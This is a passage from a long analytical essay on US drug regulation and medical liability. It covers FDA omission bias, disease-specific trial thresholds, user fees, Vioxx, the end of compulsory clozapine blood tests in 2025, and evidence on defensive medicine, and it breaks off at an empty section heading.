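In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt offered an explanation for the agency's caution. He said he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, whereas hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, gives an example of this caution in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, telling him to "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong.

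*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) gives a simple formula for this. A drug adds i to a patient's chance of survival through its benefits and subtracts r through its side effects. A patient who cares only about survival should take it whenever i is larger than r. A regulator with omission bias multiplies r by a weight w above 1. If w is 1.5, a drug that kills 10% of patients must save at least 15% to be acceptable. The regulator would reject one that saved 14%, even though more patients would survive with it than without it.

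Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that uncertainty about a new drug's risks strengthens the bias against it. In a study published in 1999, Viscusi asked 91 American state judges to choose between an old drug that kills one patient in 100,000 and a new one that kills one in 150,000 by the best estimate, but might kill as many as one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% chose the old one, mostly because they feared liability. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think regulators should prefer the uncertain drug, since they can keep it if it proves safe and withdraw it if it doesn't. When the two trained FDA officials in the early 1980s, the officials objected mainly that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide.

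This is good evidence about motives but weaker about decisions. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that outsiders cannot easily observe how the FDA balances benefit against risk, and that nobody has documented its statistical caution well. The judges were imagining themselves as drug company executives.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, gives a different account, most fully in *Reputation and Power* (2010). In Carpenter's view, the FDA protects its reputation with doctors, companies, patients and Congress, among others. Doctors prescribe an unfamiliar drug partly because they trust the agency that approved it. A reputation for strictness therefore helps even the companies that complain about it, and one bad approval can damage confidence in the other drugs the agency has approved.

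Both accounts predict that the FDA will be cautious but will speed up when delay becomes embarrassing. Carpenter found in 2002 that the agency reviewed drugs faster for diseases with richer patient groups and more press coverage. The accounts differ on whether the caution is wasteful. If Carpenter is right, a much looser FDA would approve more drugs, but doctors might trust each of them less. Estimates of deaths from delay leave out this benefit of strictness, which is as hard to see as the forgone benefits that critics want the agency to count.

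### A different threshold for each disease

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked how cautious the FDA should be, rather than why it is cautious. A trial normally succeeds only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of producing a result that good. The FDA applies much the same threshold to drugs for fatal cancers as to drugs for mild complaints.

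Their analysis considers two possibilities, to which it gives equal odds. Either the drug works, or it does nothing except cause side effects. Approving a useless drug costs each patient c₁, which they set at 0.07 for every disease, using national data on harm from medical treatment. Rejecting a drug that works costs each patient c₂, the severity of the disease:

c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

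Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The analysis also counts the harm done during the trial, when some patients take the drug if it is useless, or everyone else waits for it if it is good. It then finds the trial size and threshold that minimize the total expected loss.

For a trial of a given size, let d be the average score that a working drug would achieve, on a scale where a useless drug averages zero. The best passing score is

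d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d

If wrongly rejecting a drug and wrongly approving one do equal harm, the passing score should be halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and a working one. In the best trial for pancreatic cancer, those averages are 0 and 2.83, so the halfway score is 1.42. However, a wrong rejection for this disease does about ten times as much harm as a wrong approval, which lowers the passing score to about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. A useless drug would then pass 27.9% of the time.

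| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

By this measure, the usual threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lenient for the other five: diabetes, prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive lung disease. The final version of the paper, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives thresholds of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

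The finding of leniency is weaker than it looks. The best prostate cancer trial in the analysis has about 2,400 patients in each arm, roughly twice as many as a conventional trial, and a bigger trial can use a stricter threshold because it rarely misses a drug that works. With a conventional 1,150 patients per arm, the same formula gives a threshold of about 5%, which is looser than the FDA's 2.5%. The FDA has also usually asked for two successful trials, which reduces a useless drug's chance of passing from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,600.

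The high threshold for pancreatic cancer is also sensitive to the assumed chance that the drug works, rising from 27.9% to 51.2% if that chance is 60% instead of 50%. The analysis also assumes that the threshold doesn't affect which drugs companies test, although a looser one would attract worse drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) therefore ties the threshold to the cost of a trial divided by the profit from approval. At 27.9%, a company could expect to make money by testing a drug it knew to be useless if approval was worth more than about 3.6 times the cost of the trial. The paper recommends setting the threshold at a quarter of the cost-to-profit ratio, which should keep useless drugs below 25% of those approved.

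### AIDS, accelerated approval and user fees

AIDS patients pressed the FDA to approve drugs faster, which Rochester's doctors could not have done in the early 1970s. The patients knew which drugs companies were testing, knew that they would probably die before approval, and were organised. On 11 October 1988 they besieged the FDA's headquarters in a protest called "Seize Control of the FDA". Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs two weeks later.

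In 1992 the FDA formally adopted *accelerated approval*. It lets a company win approval for a drug against a serious disease by showing an effect on a substitute measure, such as a blood count or tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that benefit. Patients get drugs sooner, but the agency has the awkward task of withdrawing them if the later trials fail or never finish.

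The muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen shows how hard approval decisions can be. In 2016 an article from the Cato Institute accused the FDA of abandoning patients by withholding approval, and called the drug's effectiveness evident. The main study was small and compared patients with past cases instead of a control group. The FDA granted accelerated approval that September, overruling its reviewers, who thought the evidence inadequate.

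Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies agreed to pay fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and the FDA accepted review deadlines in return. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the median time to approval fell between 1993 and 2003 from 22 months to about 12 for standard drugs, and from 14 months to about 6 for drugs that offered a major advance. The share of new American drugs approved in the United States before any other country rose from 28% before the law to 50% after 1997.

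Fees and deadlines did not work as well for generic drugs. Congress copied the scheme for them in 2012, but Mulligan reports that the median wait grew from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Mulligan suggests that the 1992 law had suited manufacturers, patients and the agency, whereas faster generic approvals took money from companies already selling the drugs. In 2017 Congress renewed the fees with new priorities, and a commissioner who wanted more competition took over. Generic approvals then rose from 54 a month to 73.

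The user-fee law shortened the FDA's review but did not change the standard of evidence. Schiller testified to the Senate that the average time from the first human trials to an application is nine years. The months a review deadline can save are a small part of the wait that Peltzman and Wardell complained about.

### Whether faster reviews let through more dangerous drugs

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that the user-fee law was worth $5–19 billion to consumers and $11–13 billion to producers. It also estimates that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

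But faster reviews seem to have done some harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite work by Mary Olson on 381 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, in which shorter reviews were associated with more serious side effects. They point out that if the FDA simply spent longer on drugs that looked risky, the longer reviews should have been the ones associated with more serious side effects.

If FDA reviewers rush to meet deadlines, drugs approved just before a deadline should cause more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are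 rare, however, so the first figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they could not find the pattern in the agency's own records. Carpenter's group corrected the data, which weakened the result, but maintained that a pattern remained. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer analysis that again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. The effect is probably real but much less certain than the first headlines suggested. It also bears on how to design deadlines, since reviewers could take the same average time without a rush at the end.

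### After Vioxx

The harm caused by the painkiller Vioxx was a test of whether a visible disaster would reverse the loosening of drug approval. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999 after a six-month review. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004, when a trial showed that long-term users had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as people on placebo. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told the Senate that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths in the United States.

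Restrictions tightened in 2007, when Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies and new warnings after approval, and to require programmes that restrict how a drug reaches patients. Approvals of new drugs fell from 36 in 2004 to 18 in 2007, but the number of applications varies from year to year, so one can conclude little from a few years' figures. But Congress also renewed the user fees and deadlines in the same law, and by 2018 approvals had reached a record 59. Most of the new powers applied after a drug was on sale, the stage at which Wardell and Lasagna had thought the American system weakest.

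The FDA also tightened its rules for diabetes drugs after a 2007 analysis linked one of them, Avandia, to heart attacks. In 2008 it told companies to test new diabetes drugs for heart risks, often in trials with thousands of patients, and in 2010 it restricted Avandia to patients who could not use other drugs. It lifted the Avandia restrictions in 2013, after a review of the main trial found no clear increase in heart attacks. In 2020 it proposed replacing the heart-trial requirement with a more flexible one.

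The heart trials were expensive and probably delayed some drugs, but they also showed, to many doctors' surprise, that several new diabetes drugs prevent deaths from heart disease. Without the requirement, patients would have lost that benefit or waited longer for it. Estimates of the benefits lost to a restriction rarely include the discoveries it leads to.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's recent leaders have loosened some restrictions without a disaster or protest prompting them. In June 2025 the agency announced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision on a drug in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. Supporters see the program as proof that the usual wait is mostly bureaucratic. Critics object that officials have wide discretion in choosing the companies and that rushed reviewers may miss dangers.

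In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that the default basis for approval would be one good trial with supporting evidence, instead of two trials. They argued that modern trials are better designed and that a second one costs money and takes years. If the supporting evidence is left out of the calculation, a useless drug's chance of passing would rise from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40. In practice the standard loosens less than this, because the law had allowed a single trial since 1997 and the agency already accepted one for many cancers and rare diseases.

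The FDA has become stricter about vaccines over the same period. In May 2025 it said it would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving Covid vaccines for healthy people under 65. In November its vaccines chief told staff that Covid vaccination had killed at least ten children and proposed tougher rules for vaccines generally. Twelve former FDA commissioners objected publicly, saying the agency had not shown its evidence and the rules would delay better vaccines. Whether the rules tightened or loosened seems to have depended at least as much on who ran the agency as on any recent incident.

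The FDA's most direct response to the fixed 2.5% threshold was its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. It had issued similar guidance for medical devices in 2010. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) quotes the statistician Frank Harrell on the question these methods address: "given the data, what's the chance the treatment works?" A company testing a drug for a rare disease could use earlier studies to support a smaller trial.

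However, the draft's first approach to trial design calibrates the Bayesian method to keep the traditional limit on the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) calls this discouraging at first sight. A company that follows this approach gains a better way to use old evidence, but the limit need not vary with the severity of the disease. The draft is also not binding, as *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* points out, and its wording may change.

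Congress has not repealed the requirement that started the dispute, which is that companies prove a drug works before selling it. Jim O'Neill, whom President Trump chose for a senior health post, had earlier proposed requiring proof only of safety. The Manhattan Institute's *Expanding the Use of Real World Evidence Can Make FDA Regulatory Decisions* notes that this was the American rule until 1962.

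## Compulsory blood tests for clozapine

The FDA can also restrict a drug after approving it, by setting terms for prescribing and dispensing. It did so for more than 35 years with clozapine, an antipsychotic for people with schizophrenia who haven't responded to other drugs. Clozapine occasionally destroys a patient's neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, so the agency required regular blood tests for patients to get the drug. It dropped this requirement in 2025, although it had just concluded that the danger was as large as ever.

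### Finland and the return to the market

Clozapine went on sale in Europe in the early 1970s. In 1975 Finnish authorities reported that some patients had developed agranulocytosis, an almost complete loss of neutrophils, and that several had died. *Efficacy and safety of clozapine in psychotic disorders* gives the usual figures of 17 cases and eight deaths among 2,660 patients. *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* counts only ten true cases, seven of them fatal, among about 3,000. On either count the condition was rare but killed about half or more of the patients who developed it. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in many countries.

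A trial published in 1988 led to clozapine's return. The patients had failed to improve on at least three other antipsychotics. After six weeks, 30% of those on clozapine met the trial's standard for improvement, compared with 4% of those on an older drug. The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that patients had a blood test every week for as long as they took it. Patients also had to join a national registry, and anyone who developed agranulocytosis could never take the drug again.

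### The risk in numbers

Doctors now usually call the condition severe neutropenia, meaning fewer than 500 neutrophils per microlitre of blood. The original American label put the risk at 1.3% in the first year. The FDA (2024) compared this, in a briefing document for its outside advisers, with later estimates of 0.8% and 0.4% among patients having blood tests. It also cited a four-decade Finnish study in which 1.37% of clozapine patients developed severe neutropenia, against 0.13% of patients on other antipsychotics.

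Most cases occur early. Novartis, which sold the original brand, gave the FDA these rates in 1997, from 96,821 American patients:

| Time on clozapine | Cases per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| First 6 months | 8.6 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 0.7 |
| 2 to 3.5 years | 0.4 |
| 3.5 to 5.5 years | 0.2 |

Even the lowest of these rates is roughly 30 to 70 times that in the general population. A later study of 6,488 veterans by the FDA (2024) and the Department of Veterans Affairs found a slower decline. The rate fell to about one case per 1,000 patient-years between the first and fifth years and was slightly higher after that, though the figure for the period after the fifth year rests on only four cases.

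Before regular testing became common, 35% of reported cases of agranulocytosis were fatal. By August 1997 the figure was 3%, or 19 deaths in 585 cases. The FDA attributes the drop to the tests, which probably account for much of it, since a doctor who sees the white cell count falling can stop the drug before an infection takes hold. But hospitals also got better at treating such infections. Tests also detect brief episodes that would otherwise go unnoticed, which lowers the percentage without preventing any deaths.

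With a 1.3% risk and 35% fatality, about 46 of every 10,000 new patients would die, compared with about four at 3% fatality. The Finnish study recorded four deaths among 14,037 clozapine patients, or just under three per 10,000. Doctors who reviewed the veterans' records found one death that clozapine had definitely caused in this way and another to which it might have contributed. Testing did not prevent the definite death. The patient's neutrophil count was zero on day 23, and although doctors stopped the drug and treated the patient, death followed a month later.

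### What patients lose without clozapine

About 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023. The FDA estimates that between 814,000 and 1.2 million have schizophrenia that resists other drugs. Clozapine would not suit all of them, but the gap is very large. Among 3,407 veterans with schizophrenia or a related disorder who had attempted suicide, 9% received clozapine.

The best evidence on clozapine and suicide comes from a randomised trial in 956 high-risk patients. Over two years, 24% of patients on clozapine made a serious suicide attempt, or were admitted to hospital or watched more closely there because an attempt seemed imminent, compared with 32% on olanzapine, another antipsychotic. Only eight participants killed themselves, five of them on clozapine, so the trial could not show whether the drug prevents deaths from suicide.

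The evidence on deaths is observational. In a 2009 study of Finnish registers covering about 67,000 patients, Tiihonen and colleagues found that the death rate was 26% lower among people taking clozapine than among those taking perphenazine, an older drug. In a 2019 review, Vermeulen and colleagues found a death rate 44% lower among patients who stayed on clozapine than among those on other antipsychotics, but no clear difference when they counted everyone who had ever taken clozapine. Patients are more likely to stay on the drug if it suits them and if they are organised enough to keep appointments. The compulsory tests also meant that somebody saw them every few weeks, so part of clozapine's apparent benefit may have come from the restriction itself.

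De Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui‐Furukori (2026), in *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed*, estimate that 10,000 more prescriptions in Japan could prevent up to 400 suicides while causing one death from agranulocytosis. The figure of 400 looks too high, because about 5% of people with schizophrenia die by suicide, or 500 in 10,000, and clozapine would have to prevent four in five of those deaths. But even a tenth of the estimate, 40 suicides prevented, would far exceed the one death from agranulocytosis.

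This supports prescribing more clozapine. Whether it supports dropping compulsory tests depends on how many more people would then take the drug. Suppose testing lapsed so badly that neutropenia deaths rose from two to ten per 10,000 patients, and that clozapine prevents 40 suicides per 10,000. Dropping the requirement would save lives overall only if it increased the number of patients by more than about 27% (8 extra deaths / 30 net lives saved, each per 10,000 patients). If testing barely lapsed, a much smaller increase would be enough.

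### Looser schedules and thresholds

The FDA loosened the testing rules three times before it stopped requiring tests. Novartis asked for the first change in 1997. The company projected that ending all tests after six months would produce 3.6 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years. Doctors were already prescribing sulfasalazine and ticlopidine without compulsory tests, at rates of about 3 and at least 8 cases per 1,000 patient-years. The FDA's advisory committee recommended making tests optional after the first year. The agency rejected that advice and in 1998 only let patients switch from weekly tests to tests every two weeks after six months. In 2005, after another committee meeting, it allowed tests every four weeks after the first year.

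A patient who took clozapine for five years needed about 260 blood tests under the 1989 rules, 143 under the 1998 rules and 91 under the 2005 rules. The restriction did loosen in years without a major incident, but the first change took nine years and the second took seven.

In 2015 the FDA also changed the thresholds, after deciding that the old ones were "overly strict, empirical, outdated". Doctors could continue treatment at lower neutrophil counts and restart the drug after severe neutropenia if they judged the benefit worth the risk. The agency also set separate limits for people with benign ethnic neutropenia, a naturally low neutrophil count that is apparently harmless and common among people of African and Middle Eastern descent. The previous limits had kept many Black patients off clozapine for no medical reason. *ACKR1/Duffy‐null genotype testing for clozapine*, a British guideline,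 notes that the new American threshold for stopping the drug was 500 neutrophils per microlitre lower than the British one.

### A programme the FDA could not enforce

Along with these medical changes, the FDA introduced more paperwork. It replaced six manufacturers' registries with a single *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (REMS), a safety programme that the agency can require when it thinks a drug's label is not enough. The manufacturers run a REMS and must report periodically on how well it works. The FDA can change the programme, or end it once the drug's benefits would outweigh its risks without one. The clozapine REMS required doctors and pharmacies to pass a test and become certified, and pharmacists to get authorisation before dispensing the drug.

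The programme went wrong almost immediately. Records failed to transfer, callers waited for hours and some patients could not get their pills, which is dangerous because stopping clozapine suddenly can bring on psychosis. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would go without the drug if the system required an up-to-date test result. The FDA never enforced that requirement.

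In November 2021 a new contractor took over the programme, and every doctor, pharmacy and patient had to re-register. Treatment was again difficult to get, so the FDA told pharmacies they could dispense without authorisation. It never reversed that decision. By 2024 only about 65% of outpatients were still in the programme.

The records were also poor. The new form was meant to record neutrophils per microlitre, but many clinics apparently entered the count in thousands, so a healthy count of 8,000 was recorded as 8. The number of patients with apparent severe neutropenia rose from 176 in one report to 5,467 in the next. After seven reports, neither the FDA nor the manufacturers could say whether the programme had prevented any harm.

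Estimates of the harm the programme caused were also unreliable. The FDA first told its advisers that full enforcement could have withheld or delayed treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. In a list of corrections, the FDA (2024) withdrew that figure and reported instead that 64,208 patients had obtained clozapine through the programme's exceptions, though some of them might have got it another way.

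The lack of enforcement gave the agency evidence it could not have got from a working programme. Insurance claims showed new patients having two or three tests a month in the first six months, when the label specified about four, and the FDA's studies still found very few deaths. But in one analysis of the claims, the share of treatment episodes with no recorded test in the first six months rose from 16% before the REMS to 22% after 2020. Claims miss many tests done in hospital, so the true shares were probably lower.

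### The vote and the removal

Many people pressed the FDA to end the programme. Schizophrenia & Psychosis Action Alliance (2025) lists the Treatment Advocacy Center and a campaign group called The Angry Moms among those who contributed. The American Psychiatric Association, the National Alliance on Mental Illness and pharmacists' associations sent speakers to the advisory committee meeting on 19 November 2024. According to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*, witnesses there described delays that had led to hospital stays and, in some cases, suicide attempts.

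These campaigners could cite patients who had lost access to clozapine because of a missing form. The far larger number of people who had never been offered the drug had no such grievance.

FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) records that the committee voted 14 to 1 that reporting test results through the programme was unnecessary for safe use, and by the same margin that the programme's compulsory training was unnecessary. Most members trusted doctors to keep testing, as doctors do with cancer drugs. Several thought the programme's focus on neutropenia had distracted prescribers from clozapine's other dangers, such as heart inflammation and bowel obstruction. Only 3% of American reports of deaths among clozapine patients mentioned neutropenia.

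The case for keeping compulsory tests is strongest in the early months of treatment. Walter Dunn, whose dissent Healio (2024) reported, saw a role for them in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest. Limiting the requirement to those weeks would have kept most of the protection while freeing long-term patients from it, and I think the committee gave this option too little weight. In a survey for the FDA, 68% of prescribers said the benefits of the testing requirement outweighed its drawbacks, though 60% reported frequent delays. Only 30% of the doctors approached replied, and the survey left out doctors who avoided clozapine.

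On 24 February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, which it formally ended on 13 June. The FDA (2025) explained that the risk remained but that doctors now understood it much better than in 1989. It still recommends the same schedule of tests, but pharmacists no longer need to see the results.

The FDA kept the tests compulsory for 22 years after approving clozapine for suicidal patients in 2002, so ignorance of the forgone benefit cannot explain the delay. Outside advice was not enough to change the policy either, since the agency had overruled a panel in 1997. The requirement lasted partly because the hazard was real and the fall in deaths under testing was impressive. *End the FDA's Regulatory Barriers to Clozapine for Serious Mental Illness*, a campaigners' petition, complains that the FDA answered an earlier request in part by citing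 a single study from 1977, which implied that frequent tests prevent about 35 deaths per 10,000 patients.

By 2024 the FDA's incentives had probably changed as well. Pharmacies had been free to ignore the programme for three years, so enforcing it would have drawn attention, and the FDA would have been blamed for every patient it cut off from clozapine. Ending the programme largely formalised existing practice.

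### Fewer tests in Europe

European regulators reduced the number of tests. Patients had needed weekly tests for 18 weeks, then monthly tests for as long as treatment lasted. Under the European Medicines Agency's *PRAC recommendations on signals* (2025), patients without neutropenia can move to a test every 12 weeks after the first year and once a year after the second year. This cuts the total over five years from almost 80 tests to about 34. The American label still recommends 91 over the same period.

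The change drew on observational studies of long-term risk. St Patrick's Mental Health Services (2025) describes a study of 26,630 patients in which the weekly risk of serious neutropenia after two years was 0.001%, or about one case per 2,000 patients a year. Such evidence is directly relevant to how often patients should be tested, whereas the American review mostly examined whether doctors would test without being required to.

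### Prescribing since the removal

*Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) examined the health records of 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. New clozapine prescriptions averaged 9.9 per 10,000 patients a month before March 2025 and 15.0 afterwards, and the rise was gradual.

However, the average number of new clozapine patients fell from 154 a month to 140. The rate rose only because the number of people in the records who were not yet on clozapine fell by about a third. If the patients who remained were sicker or saw doctors more often, the rate could have risen without any change in prescribing. The study had no comparison group and did not measure blood tests or deaths, so it cannot show whether the removal did more good than harm.

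Use remained low, at about 7% of patients. Preusch and colleagues also cite a survey of 155 psychiatric nurses with advanced training. Only about a fifth said they were likely to prescribe clozapine now that the programme had ended. *Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination* (Rubio, 2026) identifies payment as a remaining obstacle, because insurers do not reimburse the extra care that clozapine patients need.

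## Doctors who practise with lawsuits in mind

When the FDA stopped requiring blood tests for clozapine, most of its advisers trusted doctors to go on testing. Even without a rule, American doctors have a reason to test, because a patient harmed after a missed warning sign can sue. *Defensive medicine* is care that a doctor chooses mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. It includes ordering extra scans, referrals and hospital admissions, and refusing risky operations or difficult patients. Because doctors adopt these restrictions themselves, no authority can repeal them, but a legislature can weaken the threat of lawsuits. Every American state has done so in some form, which lets economists check whether doctors then practise less defensively.

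### The missed diagnosis and the extra scan

To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that the doctor had a duty of care, fell short of professional standards and so caused an injury for which the law can award damages (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*). A missed cancer can meet all these conditions. The patient has a diagnosis, a date on which the doctor might have caught it, and perhaps an expert who will testify that a scan would have shown it. The jury also knows that the patient turned out to have cancer, which can lead to outcome bias.

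Someone harmed by an unnecessary scan rarely has a legal case. In 2025 Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues projected that the CT scans Americans had in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or roughly one for every 900 scans. The projection depends on disputed assumptions about the risk from low doses of radiation. Even if it is right, hardly any of those patients will be able to trace their cancer to a scan, let alone show that the scan was unnecessary. A patient whom a surgeon turns away usually has no case either, because the surgeon had no duty to operate.

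Insurance makes the extra test even more attractive. Suppose a $500 test finds a dangerous condition in one patient in 10,000, and missing it leads to a $1 million award. The test costs $5 million for every award it prevents, so a doctor who had to pay for both would skip it. In practice the patient's health insurer pays for the test. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, points out that malpractice insurance has an opposing effect, since it pays the award and could make doctors careless. But it cannot cover the time and distress of defending a claim, which takes about four years on average to resolve.

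The threat of a lawsuit is also poorly matched to negligence. Kessler cites research in which only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of the cases that did bring compensation showed no evidence of negligence. Good care therefore does little to protect doctors from being sued, and expensive care may protect them better. *Defensive Medicine*, a review for clinicians, describes a study in which doctors whose hospital patients cost $39,379 on average had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients cost $19,725. The two groups may differ in other ways, but these figures give doctors little reason to economise.

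### What doctors say they do

In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues sent a questionnaire to specialists in Pennsylvania, where malpractice premiums had risen sharply and several large insurers had recently stopped doing business. Chan notes in *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* that the 824 doctors who took part came from six high-risk specialties, including surgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine. According to Fox News' *Doctors' Malpractice Fears Hurt Health Care*, 93% said they practised defensive medicine and 92% said they ordered extra tests or referrals. In the published paper, 42% also said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue.

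Doctors surveyed in the middle of an insurance crisis had an obvious interest in saying they practised defensively. The headline figure also counts a doctor who orders an occasional needless scan the same as one who orders several a day. A better survey asked hospital doctors to rate their own orders one at a time. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* reports that they judged 28% of orders and 13% of costs at least partly defensive, but the clinicians' review puts the purely defensive share of costs at only 2.9%. So nearly every doctor in these specialties may practise defensively while only a small part of medical spending is purely defensive.

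Many doctors fear lawsuits even where few have faced one. Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues (2012) found in *Defensive Medicine in Israel* that 60% of Israeli specialists said they practised defensively, although only 25% had faced a suit. *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom* reported that 14% had experience of litigation, but 91% thought claims were increasing. The National Health Service pays the damages when its hospital doctors are negligent, so money was probably not these doctors' main worry.

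### Heart patients and soldiers

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, looked at treatment records instead of asking doctors. They followed elderly patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme, who were treated in hospital for a heart attack or other serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. They compared how spending and health changed in states that had limited malpractice liability during those years and in states that had not.

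In states that limited liability directly, for example by capping damages, hospital spending on a patient in the following year was 5 to 9% lower than it would otherwise have been. Deaths within a year, repeat heart attacks and heart failure hardly changed. Kessler estimates that the extra treatment encouraged by liability had cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient alive after a year. The saving was larger for patients with the milder form of heart disease, for whom intensive treatment is more often optional.

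This result has not held up well. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* reports a similar fall in spending after the caps of the 1980s when it uses similar controls, but the fall shrinks almost to zero when it adds more controls. The paper also finds that caps adopted in nine states between 2002 and 2005 had no significant effect on Medicare's hospital spending and raised its spending on doctors' services by 4 to 5%.

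The US military offers a sharper test, because active-duty soldiers cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families can, and so can soldiers sent to civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in a paper also called *Defensive Medicine*, compared soldiers treated on base with soldiers treated elsewhere. Any difference could reflect the way base hospitals work and not only the law, so they subtracted the corresponding difference for family members and other patients who could sue in both places. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which sent soldiers to civilian doctors for reasons unrelated to their health.

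Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received roughly 5% less inpatient care. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports a 22% reduction in diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign of higher death rates or more readmissions, though they call their evidence "suggestive". In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they concluded that defensive medicine exists but accounts for a limited share of American health spending. That seems fair, given that complete immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient care by only about 5%.

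### Reforms that changed little

In 2003 Texas capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, with a limit of $250,000 against doctors. If fear of lawsuits had been driving up costs, spending should have fallen, especially in counties where patients had sued most often. Courtemanche and Garuccio list two studies of the reform, by Paik and colleagues (2012) and Born and colleagues (2017). Neither found a detectable effect on overall spending or on what health insurers paid out.

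Texas also gave emergency doctors much stronger protection that year, and Georgia and South Carolina did the same in 2005. Patients in those states now had to prove gross negligence. RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce* (2014) describes this as consciously disregarding the need for reasonable care while knowing that serious injury was likely. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared 3.8 million Medicare records from these states and their neighbours between 1997 and 2011. It found no reduction in CT or MRI scans or hospital admissions in any of the three states. Charges fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%.

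Births are a harder case, because an obstetrician can be sued for doing a caesarean as well as for failing to do one. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) used US birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages increased caesareans and complications of labour. A reform that made each defendant pay only a fair share of an award reduced both. Under the old rule, a patient could collect the entire award from whichever defendant had the most money, often the hospital, so the reform left more of the risk with the doctor. These results suggest that the threat of a lawsuit had been discouraging some unnecessary operations.

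Later studies of births have produced mixed results. Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings that malpractice reforms reduced intensive procedures in childbirth, ten that reforms increased them and 30 of no clear effect. Safrin (2018), in *The C-Section Epidemic*, found that women in states with caps are no less likely to have a caesarean than women elsewhere, though a simple comparison of states cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of other differences between them.

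Mello, Chandra and colleagues (2010), in *National Costs Of The Medical Liability System*, estimated that the liability system cost $55.6 billion in 2008, or 2.4% of US health spending. Defensive medicine accounted for $45.6 billion of that, according to California Healthline's *Medical Malpractice Tab Now Greater Than $55B Annually, Study Finds*, which is about 2% of health spending and eight times what patients received in malpractice payments. Later papers sometimes mistakenly quote the full $55 billion as the cost of defensive medicine. McKnight's reports that Mello and colleagues urged caution about the defensive medicine figure because it relied on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations".

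### Why the estimates differ

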